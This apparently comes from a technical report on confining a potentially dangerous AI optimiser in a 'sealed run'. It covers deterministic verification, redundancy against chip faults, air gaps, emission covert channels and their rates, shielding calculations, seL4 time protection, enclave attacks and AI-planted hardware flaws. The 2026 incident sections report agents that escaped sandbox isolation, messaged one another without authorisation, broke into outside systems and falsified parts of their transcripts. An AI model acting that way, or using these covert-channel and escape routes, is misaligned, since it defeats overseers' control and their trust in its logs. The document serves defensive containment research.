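*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every rounding decision of a GPU. For one of the two main building blocks of a language model, the emulator matched four types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit. Part of it is a four-gigabyte table of the hardware's results for one exponential function. Cankaya also found one real source of randomness, atomic adds in certain kernels for models whose weights are stored as small integers. This supports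 Karim's warning, since integer weights did not make the computation deterministic.

Another approach is to keep floating-point numbers and force every chip to add them in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps, which adds under 30% overhead for large matrix multiplications and around 60% for a small Llama model. Integer arithmetic looks preferable for a sealed run if it is fast enough, because it can be completely specified without measuring any chip.

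### Replaying and comparing runs

Operators can replay a deterministic run if they keep the program, the input, the step count and the memory size. For a run on GPUs, Cankaya also lists the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips, and the batch size at each pass. Operators then don't need a detailed log during the run, because they can decide afterwards which steps to examine. Whatever they read from the replay adds to the output bits. The replay runs the same optimiser, so it needs the same seal.

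An audit is much stricter when every bit has to match, because any numerical deviation is then evidence of a fault, tampering or an incomplete record. If auditors accept approximate matches, someone who controls the machine can hide a message or extra computation in what looks like rounding error. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can bound the capacity of this covert channel but not close it.

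Replaying a very long run in full may take too much computation, but checking a sample is a poor substitute because it can easily miss a rare alteration. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with a probability of about 96%. If someone has altered only one segment in a run of a million, the same number of checks would find it with a probability of only 0.32%. That one segment may be enough to change the answer, and later segments would look correct because each follows properly from the altered state before it.

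Running several copies at once checks every segment. Arun and colleagues describe how to settle a disagreement between two copies without repeating the whole computation. Each machine records hashes of its intermediate states, and a referee finds the first point at which the hashes differ. The referee then recomputes only the operation at that point to see which machine was wrong. This yields the correct result if at least one machine is honest, but the referee accepts a wrong result if all of them are dishonest. In a sealed run, the referee should sit inside the seal, because the hashes and intermediate states would otherwise be visible from outside.

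Agreement between copies is not evidence that the answer is safe. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that returns zeros for every prompt, which is deterministic but useless. If an optimiser's program leads to a harmful answer, every correct copy will return that answer, and so will every repetition of an identical run. Even with a fixed number of steps, the finishing time in seconds can vary and carry information, because some instructions take longer than others.

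### Chips that miscalculate

The equation for s_T describes an abstract machine, and real chips sometimes depart from it without warning. When a program ends normally but its output is wrong, engineers call it silent data corruption. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that can cause it. The figure ranges from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms, and they treat these counts as lower bounds because their tests miss some defects. Meta (2025), in *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable*, reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for stray bit flips, an older problem.

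A defective chip produces incorrect outputs only occasionally. In Google's tests, the median rate for known defective processors was 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. For defective AI accelerators running real training jobs, it was 916,000.

Testing the hardware before a run misses many defective machines. On one Google platform, tests before deployment found only 12% of the machines that eventually proved defective. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, report that the usual benchmarks miss over 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. They studied 23 such GPUs and found that faults often appeared with age and depended heavily on the data, so a GPU could pass a general stress test but fail on one particular training input. Their diagnostic system replays the exact job that went wrong, so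 determinism is useful for diagnosis too.

Google's figures allow a rough estimate for a sealed run. Suppose a run takes 100 hours on one randomly chosen chip. The chance that the chip is defective is about 0.001, and a typical defective chip produces about 0.082 wrong outputs in that time. If any such error spoils the result, the probability of a silently wrong result is about

q = 0.001 × 0.082 = 0.000082,

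or one in 12,000. Now suppose three copies run on separate chips that fail independently. If the operators accept the majority result, at least two copies must be wrong for an error to get through, which has a probability of about 3q². If they accept only a unanimous result, all three must be wrong, with a probability of q³.

| Rule for accepting a result | Undetected error, one chip per copy | Undetected error, 1,000 chips per copy |
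|---|---|---|
| One copy, no comparison | 1 in 12,000 | about 8% |
| At least two of three agree | at most 1 in 50 million | at most about 2% |
| All three agree | at most 1 in 1.8 trillion | at most about 0.05% |

The entries for three copies are upper bounds because the wrong copies must also agree with one another. But if the answer is a single bit, two wrong answers always agree. The comparison should therefore cover a hash of the whole final memory, because two unrelated errors are very unlikely to produce the same hash.

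Requiring all the copies to agree means that some runs will give no answer. With one chip per copy, about one run in 4,000 would end in disagreement, but with 1,000 chips per copy, more than one in five would. Mitra and colleagues note that safety-critical systems already use triple redundancy, and that it takes a lot of energy, time and chip area.

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. Three copies of the same chip design may share a flaw, and a deterministic run gives all three the same data. If a shared flaw had even a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting every copy in the same way, that risk would outweigh both of the single-chip probabilities for three copies in the table. The copies should therefore use chips from different designers, which is possible only if the arithmetic gives identical bits on all of them. A shared interpreter or compiler can also contain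 an error that affects every copy. The program that compares the results has to be simple enough to trust.

Random-failure rates are also a poor guide to how often faults will occur when an optimiser searches for them. Faults depend on the data being processed, so the optimiser's choice of computation could make one more likely, even without deliberately induced memory faults. A fault could even give the optimiser information about the chip that was not in its input, if a calculation returned a different result from the one it already had.

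### Grading determinism

On the abstract machine, determinism is a limit that holds however intelligent the optimiser is. The induction covers every program, and no program can read a clock that its machine does not have. Determinism limits how the outside can influence the run.

On real hardware, determinism can be a conditional limit. It depends on the interpreter following its specification, on nothing else on the host being able to alter its memory, and on the hardware either computing correctly or failing in a way that the comparison detects. Running a small verified interpreter on three different chip designs gives operators good reason to believe these assumptions hold when faults are accidental. If the optimiser can cause faults, operators also need evidence that the hardware resists it. A production model server does not qualify just because it runs in a mode labelled deterministic,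 since such modes failed in tests by Qin and colleagues. Those tests used prompts of random tokens, with only the lengths chosen to probe likely weak points.

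## Cutting the machine off: air gaps and physical emissions

A small interpreter gives the optimiser no instruction for using a network, but the host may still have a network card, and a flaw in the interpreter could let the optimiser access it. Operators can isolate the host by configuration, using firewalls, filters or permissions to restrict what passes through its connection, or by an air gap, which leaves the host with no network connection.

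### Isolation by configuration in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies reported failures of isolation that relied on configuration. OpenAI runs many training and evaluation tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not enabled internet access or contact between agents for many environments in a series of training runs. The agents obtained both because their sandboxes still shared an internal service that could reach the internet. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

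Agents first exchanged an unauthorised message on 12 May and first accessed the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the messaging between agents. OpenAI had rebuilt the shared service by 8 July, and agents regained internet access that same day. The alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

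METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the week of the attack at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages in which an agent disguised what it was doing. Operators therefore can't judge whether a seal has held from logs that the contained system can alter.

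Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic believed the models had no internet access, and had told them so, but a misunderstanding with the partner that built the test environments had left the access on. Anthropic found the incidents, the earliest from April, on 24 July, in a search of 141,006 runs prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it could contact had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed, which dated from January and involved an environment from the same partner.

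All of these were agents with tools on networked machines, and most of the serious cases came from tests that asked them to break into other computers. The cases are weak evidence about what an optimiser could do on a machine with no network, but better evidence about operators, because two well-resourced companies were wrong for weeks or months about what their own machines could reach. Isolation by configuration only delays an optimiser, for the same reason that a virtual machine does, and at Anthropic the rule everyone relied on was not in force.

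### What an air gap removes

An air gap is easier to check than a firewall, because an inspector can look for cables and radio cards without understanding any software. Switching off Wi-Fi in the settings isn't enough, because a program with enough control over the host could switch it back on, so the operators have to remove the radio hardware. Many servers also contain a management controller, a second small computer that lets administrators operate the machine remotely, and the operators have to disconnect its network port too.

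Someone must still carry the program in and the answer out. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) gives Stuxnet, the malware that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010, as an example of an attack on a separated network. Stuxnet had to get in, but the operators of a sealed run load the optimiser themselves, so what leaves the machine matters more to them. A drive that has been in the machine can carry out far more than the answer, which is a reason to use a one-way output link instead.

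An air gap prevents the machine from sending network traffic, however intelligent the program running on it, provided the inspection found every connection. But the machine still draws power, gets warm, makes noise and gives off radio waves, and an air gap alone does nothing about these.

### The 131-B2 and emission security

Engineers discovered by accident that such emissions can carry messages. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype traffic with one-time tapes, which are random keys used for only one message each. No amount of computation can break this cipher if it is used properly. A Bell Telephone mixer called the 131-B2 combined the message with the key. According to *TEMPEST*, a once-secret history from the US National Security Agency, a researcher at Bell's laboratory noticed a spike on a distant oscilloscope each time the mixer advanced a step. He found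 that he could read the original message from the spikes.

The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory. In response, Bell's engineers recorded signals for about an hour while in a building across the street from one of the Corps' cipher centres. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell Labs suggested three countermeasures, all still in use. Shielding encloses the machine in metal to hold back radiation and magnetic fields. Filtering removes unwanted signals from the power and signal lines. Masking here means producing so many other signals that the important one is hard to pick out. Bell built a modified mixer with shielding and filtering, but it was so thoroughly enclosed that it overheated easily and was very awkward to maintain and operate. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to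 control an area about 100 feet across around their equipment.

The problem was then largely forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. Filters dealt fairly well with the signals on the wires, but the radiation through the air continued. A new policy required cipher centres to control the ground for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletype machines at once, or obtain a waiver. NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". The zone was the largest that most stations could manage, and nobody had shown that interception was impossible beyond it.

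Every cipher machine that the agency tested radiated, and several remedies failed. Engineers modified teletypes so that all the relays moved together, producing one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character. They also tried hydraulics, and a balanced system of ten wires meant to make every signal look the same, but they could not keep the wires balanced. The voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving in a machine, and microphones in the room could record the machinery clearly enough to reveal the text. Ordinary soundproofing made the acoustic problem worse because it removed echoes from the recording.

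Modern standards replace the arbitrary zone with measurements. NATO grades equipment by how close an eavesdropper might get, from about a metre to about a hundred metres, and keeps the emission limits secret. A 1994 NSA specification requires shielded rooms to reduce radio waves by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies up to 10 GHz. For magnetic fields at 1 kHz it requires only about 20 decibels, a factor of 100, because metal walls block slowly changing fields much less effectively.

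### Covert channels and the receivers they need

The leak from the 131-B2 was unintentional, and *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) calls such a leak a side channel. An optimiser could also leak information deliberately, by choosing what to compute. Researchers have built many covert channels of this kind to find out how much an air-gapped computer can leak. Park and colleagues collected most of the rates and ranges below. The figure for loudspeakers comes from an experiment by Hanspach and Goetz that *DiskFiltration* (2016) describes.

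| Class and source | Data rate | Range | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: graphics card | 100–400 bit/s | 1–7 m | Shielded room |
| Radio: memory bus | 1–2 bit/s | 1–1.5 m | Shielded room |
| Acoustic: loudspeaker | 20 bit/s | 19.7 m | No speakers or microphones |
| Acoustic: power supply | up to 50 bit/s | up to 5 m | No microphones in or near the room |
| Acoustic: cooling fan | up to 900 bits per hour | up to 8 m | Fixed fan speed |
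| Optical: disk light | up to 4,000 bit/s | Line of sight | Remove the light; no windows |
| Optical: screen brightness | 5–10 bit/s | up to 9 m | No screen |
| Thermal: whole computer | up to 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | Keep other machines and heat sensors away |
| Power: supply line | 10 bit/s | Length of the line | Filter, or a supply inside the seal |

These figures depend heavily on the receiver. A phone camera reads the disk light at about 120 bit/s, and only a dedicated light sensor reaches 4,000 bit/s. For the memory bus, *LED-it-GO* (2017) gives up to 1,000 bit/s, far above the survey's figure. The table leaves out channels without complete measurements, including low-frequency magnetic fields, which a processor can modulate and which pass through an ordinary metal cage.

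Researchers keep finding new channels. In October 2026, *SPECTER* introduced one that uses a computer's control over the power to its USB devices, without hiding anything in the data sent to them. It needs an attached device that responds in a distinguishable way, so it doesn't work on a machine with nothing plugged in. Removing a loudspeaker or a light permanently ends that part's signal. But working through a list of parts only delays the optimiser, because it may use a part that nobody has thought of, as Lampson's doubts about complete lists would suggest.

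In nearly all these experiments, someone is deliberately receiving the signal. *SmartAttack* (2025) lists the receivers: a phone with an FM radio, an observer watching a light, a magnetic sensor, an accelerometer, or the temperature sensors of an adjacent computer. Park and colleagues explicitly assume that malicious software is already on the isolated machine, that a receiver is within range and knows the code in advance, and that nothing interferes with the transmission. The experimenters make these assumptions because they are studying spies, who can plant both the software and the receiver.

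An optimiser in a sealed run may have no accomplice outside. It would then have nobody to agree a code with and no way of learning whether a signal arrived, so the published transmission rates probably overstate what it could achieve. It can still affect ordinary equipment that responds to the machine, such as a cooling system or another computer that logs its temperature, and someone may read the log later.

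A shared code may not need prior agreement either. The OpenAI agents had not arranged to meet, yet more than 50 of them found their main message board and joined in within a few hours of its first message. They were reading text on a shared service, which is much easier than noticing a pattern in radio noise. But if copies of the optimiser, or closely related systems, are running elsewhere, they might recognise a signal that people would miss.

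Operators also can't easily establish that nobody is listening. In 1962, an American officer in Japan was making a routine inspection of the ground around his cipher centre when he found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital across the street. It was gone the next day, although counter-intelligence staff had tried to watch it overnight. Two years later, the discovery of more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow caused an outcry. A conditional limit therefore shouldn't depend on nobody listening, and designers of a seal should assume the best possible receiver outside the area the operators really control.

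Signals can also travel inwards. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat and Davidovich (2025) turned circuit boards without radios into radio receivers. The tracks on the board served as antennas, and the chip's analogue-to-digital converter, which turns voltages into numbers, served as the detector. One ordinary evaluation board received up to 100,000 bits a second from tens of metres away. The attack required malicious code on the board to read the converter. A deterministic interpreter has no instruction for reading the converter, so an optimiser running inside it would first have to escape.

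### Circuits that evolved to use their surroundings

Some searches have found physical effects of this sort without a human attacker, a plan or any knowledge of physics. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the best-known case in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, and he used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections can be changed by loading new settings. A genetic algorithm generated settings, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from those that scored best. The circuit had only 100 logic cells and no clock to measure the tones against.

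After several thousand generations, Thompson's evolved circuit worked almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. These cells presumably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. The design also did less well on a different part of the chip, or at temperatures outside the range in which it evolved.

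Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They were evolving an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from transistors joined by programmable switches. Some of the successful circuits picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating their own signal, with the circuit board's tracks serving as an antenna.

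Both experiments show that a search will use any physical effect that improves its score, including effects the designers left out of their model. This weakens the argument that a seal is safe because the optimiser would never think of a particular way out, since both searches found these effects without reasoning. But the experiments are much less direct evidence about a sealed optimiser. Thompson's algorithm changed the circuit itself, and because the circuit had no clock, its analogue behaviour could affect the result. A program on an ordinary computer changes only the data in a fixed circuit, whose clock and voltage thresholds are designed to stop small physical variations from changing a bit.

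The two searches also received a measurement after every attempt. A sealed optimiser gets no measurement of what escapes from the building, so it cannot find a radio channel by trial and error. It would have to work one out from its knowledge of the host, which the threat model allows it to have. Operators could accidentally supply the missing feedback by running many versions of an optimiser and keeping those that performed well, since some might have done so through an effect that nobody was measuring.

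### How much gets through a shielded room

Operators need not foresee every trick if they limit the power that reaches an outside receiver. Reductions in power are usually measured in decibels (dB). A reduction of 10 dB divides power by 10 and one of 20 dB divides it by 100, so the decibel values of successive reductions add. Power itself can be given in dBm, the number of decibels above or below one milliwatt.

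Suppose that the machine can radiate at most 10 nanowatts at around 100 MHz, which is −50 dBm and fairly typical of the stray emission from office equipment. The room's shielding removes 100 dB. Spreading over 10 metres of open space removes another 32 dB before the signal reaches a simple antenna. The received power is

−50 − 100 − 32 = −182 dBm.

The receiver also picks up thermal noise, which at room temperature is −174 dBm for each hertz of bandwidth. Over a bandwidth of 1 MHz, or a million hertz, this comes to

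−174 + 60 = −114 dBm.

The signal is 68 dB weaker than the noise, a ratio of S/N = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Claude Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which any code can carry information reliably through such noise:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N) = 10⁶ × log₂(1 + 1.6 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.23 bit/s,

where B is the bandwidth in hertz. Using more bandwidth would hardly help the sender, because it lets in more noise as well. The next table repeats the calculation for other arrangements and adds up the total for a run of 100 hours.

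| Shielding | Distance | Capacity | Most in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | about 10 million bit/s | about 4 trillion bits |
| 100 dB | 10 m | 0.23 bit/s | about 80,000 bits |
| 100 dB | 100 m | 0.0023 bit/s | about 800 bits |
| 150 dB | 10 m | 0.0000023 bit/s | about 0.8 bits |

A room that meets the NSA specification cuts the channel's capacity by a factor of more than 40 million, but could still leak far more than a one-bit answer. Keeping the total leak over a run below one bit takes about 150 dB of shielding, which might require one shielded room inside another. The leak is proportional to the length of the run, so shortening a run from 100 hours to one reduces it as much as 20 dB of extra shielding would. An eavesdropper can cancel that reduction by using a directional antenna with 20 dB of gain.

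A leak totalling less than one bit still violates noninterference. Shannon's formula applies to reliable messages, and an observer who only has to tell two known signals apart can do better than chance with less than one bit. In the last row of the table, an ideal receiver listening for the whole 100 hours would guess right about 86% of the time. Another 33 dB of attenuation would reduce this to 51%. Operators can make the influence as small as their budget allows, but never exactly zero.

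Shielding gives a limit that depends on the operators having measured each term in the calculation. The emitted power is the hardest term to justify, because an optimiser might find a pattern of activity that radiates more strongly than any test program. One safe ceiling is the electrical power the machine draws. A 1-kilowatt machine that turned all its power into radio waves would emit +60 dBm, and the room would need 110 dB more shielding. That is extremely pessimistic for a computer, but any lower figure depends on evidence about the hardware. The operators also need to test the walls with the doors shut and the cables in place, and retest them later, because a worn door seal can greatly reduce the shielding.

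The same calculation should include distance, which also gives a conditional limit if the operators can keep people and devices out of the area. Distance is especially useful against low-frequency magnetic fields. Close to their source, these weaken with roughly the cube of the distance, so moving ten times further away reduces them by about 60 dB, while the 1994 specification requires 20 dB from the walls at 1 kHz. Filters on the power line can be graded like shielding if someone has measured how much they remove, including at very low frequencies, where slow changes in the load are hard to filter out. A battery inside the shielded room removes the need for a power line, but the heat still needs a way out.

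Masking emissions with extra noise is a weaker protection. The operators of the ten teletypes made interception harder without knowing by how much, so they could only count on delaying it. If the noise has a known strength and comes from a source outside the optimiser's control, Shannon's formula can be used to calculate the channel's reduced capacity, but as Lampson noted, noise only slows a channel down. Holding the machine's power draw and fan speed constant is better where the hardware allows it, because it leaves less signal to hide.

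## Isolating the hardware

Shielding weakens signals leaving the room, but it doesn't prevent another program on the same machine from detecting how the optimiser affects the components they share. Anything that program later writes or sends can carry the information further. Operators therefore have to decide what else, if anything, may use the hardware.

A dedicated machine executes only the sealed run. A partition gives the run part of a shared machine and relies on an operating-system kernel or a hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) to keep the parts separate. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area that the processor maintains. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter it.

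| Arrangement | Who else uses the hardware | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machine | Nobody | The chips and firmware, and the check that nothing else is running |
| Partition | Programs in other partitions | The chips and firmware, the kernel or hypervisor, and the hardware's means of separating programs |
| Enclave | The host system and its other programs | The manufacturer's chip design, enclave firmware and cryptographic keys |

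### How programs sense each other

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Two programs that share one compete for space, so each can detect the other. One program, the receiver, fills the cache, waits while the other, the sender, runs, and then times how long it takes to read its own data back. Slow reads mean the sender has displaced some of that data, so the sender can transmit a message by varying how much of the cache it uses. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) lists other parts of a processor that retain traces of earlier activity, including the branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next. A program can also detect how heavily another program running at the same time is using the connection to main memory.

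Programs can also communicate through a shared operating system. If two programs call the same kernel, one can leave traces of the kernel's code in the cache, which the other can detect by timing. The scheduler gives programs turns to run, and when a program's turn begins can reveal how much data the previous program changed, because more changed data takes longer to clear up. Interrupts, which are signals from devices that need the processor's attention, can carry a few bits per turn.

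A deterministic interpreter provides no clock, so the optimiser cannot receive messages in these ways. The optimiser can still send them, because the receiver is outside the seal and has its own clock.

### Partition, flush and pad

Ge and colleagues propose that operating systems prevent such leaks with "time protection". They built it into seL4, a very small kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The kernel partitions shared components where it can, flushes (resets) the others whenever it switches between programs, and pads every switch to take the same amount of time.

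To divide a cache, the kernel uses the fact that a page of memory, the unit in which it hands out memory, can occupy only certain parts of the cache. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour", and programs with different colours cannot displace each other's data. The number of colours is

S / (wP),

where S is the size of the cache, P is the size of a page, and w is the number of places in the cache where a given piece of data may go. A 1 MB cache with 4 KB pages and w = 16 has 16 colours. A 32 KB cache with w = 8 has only one, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to flush it. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel.

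A flush takes longer when the cache holds more changed data, which is why the kernel pads the switch. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Heiser, Klein and Murray set the rule

next start ≥ previous start + time slice + padding.

The padding has to cover the slowest possible flush and any delay in handling the timer signal that ends a turn.

To confine an untrusted program, Ge and colleagues let only one partition execute at a time. If partitions ran simultaneously, their shared connection to memory would be a fast covert channel, which they think current hardware probably cannot close. Time protection therefore cannot guarantee that a sealed run stays confined on a server where other customers' programs run at the same time. The sealed run could take turns with those programs, but this would save little compared with using a separate machine.

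Time protection may be more useful within a dedicated machine, which still needs a trusted program to hold the answer until the release time. If that program shares memory with the optimiser, its reads can change the cache in ways the optimiser can detect by timing. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that copying the data between separate areas of memory removes this channel, with an overhead of about 19–34% per page.

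### What the proofs establish

Measurement alone cannot show that a channel is closed. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports a leak of 0.0096 bits per observation through a shared kernel. At 100 observations a second, this would come to about 350,000 bits over a 100-hour run. With separate kernels, the apparent leak fell to 0.0001 bits per observation, which is within sampling error. A real leak of that size could therefore go undetected, and it would amount to 3,600 bits over the same run.

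Existing proofs show that seL4 has no storage channels in any state that the kernel tracks. A storage channel lets one program leave information where another can read it. These proofs do not cover timing. Buckley and colleagues proved that no secret reaches the hardware state that another partition can observe through timing if every operation stays within the running partition's memory, the kernel switches between partitions correctly, and the system already protects confidentiality in the ordinary sense.

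The remaining work is to show that seL4 meets these conditions. In September 2026, Sison reported that the proof for the kernel's abstract model was still in progress, with the proof for the C code to follow. The team has replaced its original approach, which had broken more than 685 existing proofs.

Trying to prove the property has already exposed a mistake. Ge and colleagues had loaded shared kernel data into the cache in a fixed order, expecting this to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues found that the state is still unknown, because manufacturers generally don't disclose exactly how a cache chooses which data to discard.

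The theorem also requires a processor that can reset all the state inside a core, the part that executes instructions, and a kernel that can divide the caches outside the core. The longest time this reset can take must be known. The model covers a single core that runs one program at a time and leaves out heat, power, radio emission and memory controllers.

Complete time protection is impossible on present hardware, according to *Time Protection*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that works on seL4. Mainstream Intel and Arm processors contain state that no instruction can fully reset. Researchers at ETH Zurich added a suitable instruction, fence.t, to an open-source processor core based on RISC-V, a public instruction set. The instruction made the core only 0.4% larger. Their first attempts show how easy it is to miss something. In *Systematic Prevention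 of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues found that a reset signal lasting one clock cycle was too short, because it reached different components at different times.

Another gap is how to choose the padding. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a tool that can now analyse the whole kernel to find its longest running time, but the results are not yet meaningful because the tool still uses placeholder values for instruction speeds.

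A partition under an ordinary hypervisor is only a delay. seL4 gives a conditional limit on storage channels if the processor matches the assumptions of its proofs. Its protection against timing channels is currently a delay. On a single core with fence.t, that protection could become a conditional limit once the proofs are complete and the hardware is verified.

### Findings against commercial enclaves

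According to *TEE.fail*, current enclaves aim to provide hardware-backed confidentiality and integrity for whole virtual machines or GPUs. Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both also offer attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what is running, which a remote customer can check.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to defeat these guarantees. Some need only control of the host's software or firmware. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a malicious host redirect a program inside a protected virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports an attack that worked every time and gave the host full access to protected memory while the processor still reported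 that its protection was active. *SKYFALL* reports that privileged software can recover data that a protected virtual machine leaves in an AMD cache.

Other attacks require someone to insert a device between the processor and its memory. The TEE.fail attack used such a device to extract attestation keys from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these keys also undermine Nvidia's GPU enclaves, because an attacker can run AI workloads without protection while appearing to use it. In the DDRop attack, the device discards some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current (SC Media, *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*). Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data is validly encrypted.

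Attestation can fail even when the enclave works. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes attacks in which a customer checks a genuine machine but ends up connected to a compromised one.

| Finding | Guarantee affected | Access needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Integrity on AMD | Privileged control of the host | Microcode updates |
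| Fabricked | Confidentiality, integrity and attestation on AMD | Control of the host, including its firmware | Firmware updates |
| TDXRay | Confidentiality on Intel | Control of the host | Careful programming inside the enclave |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of keys on Intel and AMD, and attestation for Nvidia GPUs | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel treats the attack as out of scope |
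| DDRop | Memory integrity on Intel and AMD | Control of the host, brief physical access and a device costing under $200 | No simple software patch |
| Redirected attestation | Certainty about which machine is at the other end | A compromised machine to receive the connection | None of seven methods tested prevented it |

The physical attacks matter most when someone else owns the machine, because an optimiser cannot install a circuit board and operators who control the room can keep other people from doing so. But a program can also corrupt memory without outside help, through the Rowhammer effect, in which repeated access to some rows of a memory chip changes bits in neighbouring rows. Both ordinary memory and GPU memory can be vulnerable. Researchers have triggered the effect from JavaScript in a web browser, so limiting a program to a high-level language does not rule it out. Error-correcting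 memory repairs many of these changes but not all. Leaving unused rows around the interpreter's memory also makes that memory harder for the optimiser to corrupt.

### Keeping an operator out and keeping a program in

An enclave is designed to protect the program inside it from a possibly malicious host, whereas a sealed run must protect the host from the program. Encrypted memory prevents the host from reading the optimiser's data, but it doesn't prevent the optimiser from signalling to the host by varying its use of the cache.

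Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host could infer private data from a protected program's memory use. Intel answered that observing shared caches and timing is "architecturally permitted", and that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak by following Intel's programming advice. This answer is reasonable for a bank, which wants its program to keep customers' data secret. An optimiser has no reason to follow the advice and may try to send a signal. Ge and colleagues therefore argue that only mandatory enforcement, which doesn't rely on a program's cooperation, can confine it.

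Cloud providers have little reason to build this kind of enforcement, because their customers' virtual machines normally have network access and can send information out openly. Closing covert channels between those machines would therefore achieve little. An enclave can also make a sealed run harder to supervise, since it hides the optimiser from the people responsible for it.

An enclave can therefore at best delay an optimiser's escape. It also does no more than delay outsiders trying to get in, because after two years of such findings an operator has no good reason to assume that no flaws remain.

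### Parts that nobody has fully inspected

A dedicated machine avoids sharing hardware with other programs, but an ordinary server contains several computers. Besides the management controller, it may have a security processor that runs its own software. Firmware starts the machine before the operating system loads. Microcode, a layer of updatable instructions inside the main processor, determines how that processor carries out some operations.

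Manufacturers have recently found or confirmed flaws in several of these parts. In June 2025, MiTAC Computing, a server manufacturer, told customers about an AMD update to stop attackers from loading malicious microcode. Audits found that a privileged attacker could switch on a debugging interface in AMD's processors, a flaw that AMD (2026) rates at 8.7 out of 10 for severity. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on the security processor. Intel (2026) reports high-severity flaws in the module that manages its TDX enclaves.

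The manufacturers responded with firmware or microcode updates. Operators of a sealed run can use the update mechanism to repair the machine, but an optimiser that escapes from the interpreter might use it to make lasting changes. Each update also adds code from the manufacturer that the operators have to trust.

Open designs address part of this problem. Anyone can read the source of the RISC-V core with fence.t, but design software still has to translate it into circuits, and a factory has to make them. Inspectors can compare sample chips with the design under a microscope, which is easier if the factory uses an older process with larger features. Examining every layer destroys the samples, so the chip that executes the run can't have been examined this way. Some changes to a transistor's chemistry don't appear in an optical image. Comparing the outputs of chips from different designers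 can reveal a wrong answer, but not a chip that computes correctly while leaking information.

Dedicating a commercial server to the run limits leaks to other programs, provided the operators have established that no others are running, including on the management controller. This only delays an optimiser that reaches the firmware.

### Designs written by AI

AI systems could be used to remove these accumulated flaws by redesigning the chip until it has no known errors and rewriting the software with a proof that it is correct, but an AI system could also plant a flaw that no test would find. Such a flaw might combine an unusual but valid piece of code, a subtle compiler error and a timing fault in the chip, each harmless-looking alone. If the flaw appeared only when a particular 64-bit number was present, trying every possible number at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A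 formal proof could exclude some of these flaws, but a proof about the chip's logic would not cover its timing or electrical behaviour.

One possible reply is that elaborate planted flaws must be very rare among the designs that meet the specification, so a design chosen at random from them would almost certainly not have one. The operators can't list all these designs, but they can narrow the designer's options by imposing random requirements, such as how many registers (small storage locations in a processor) the code may use or where it must declare its variables.

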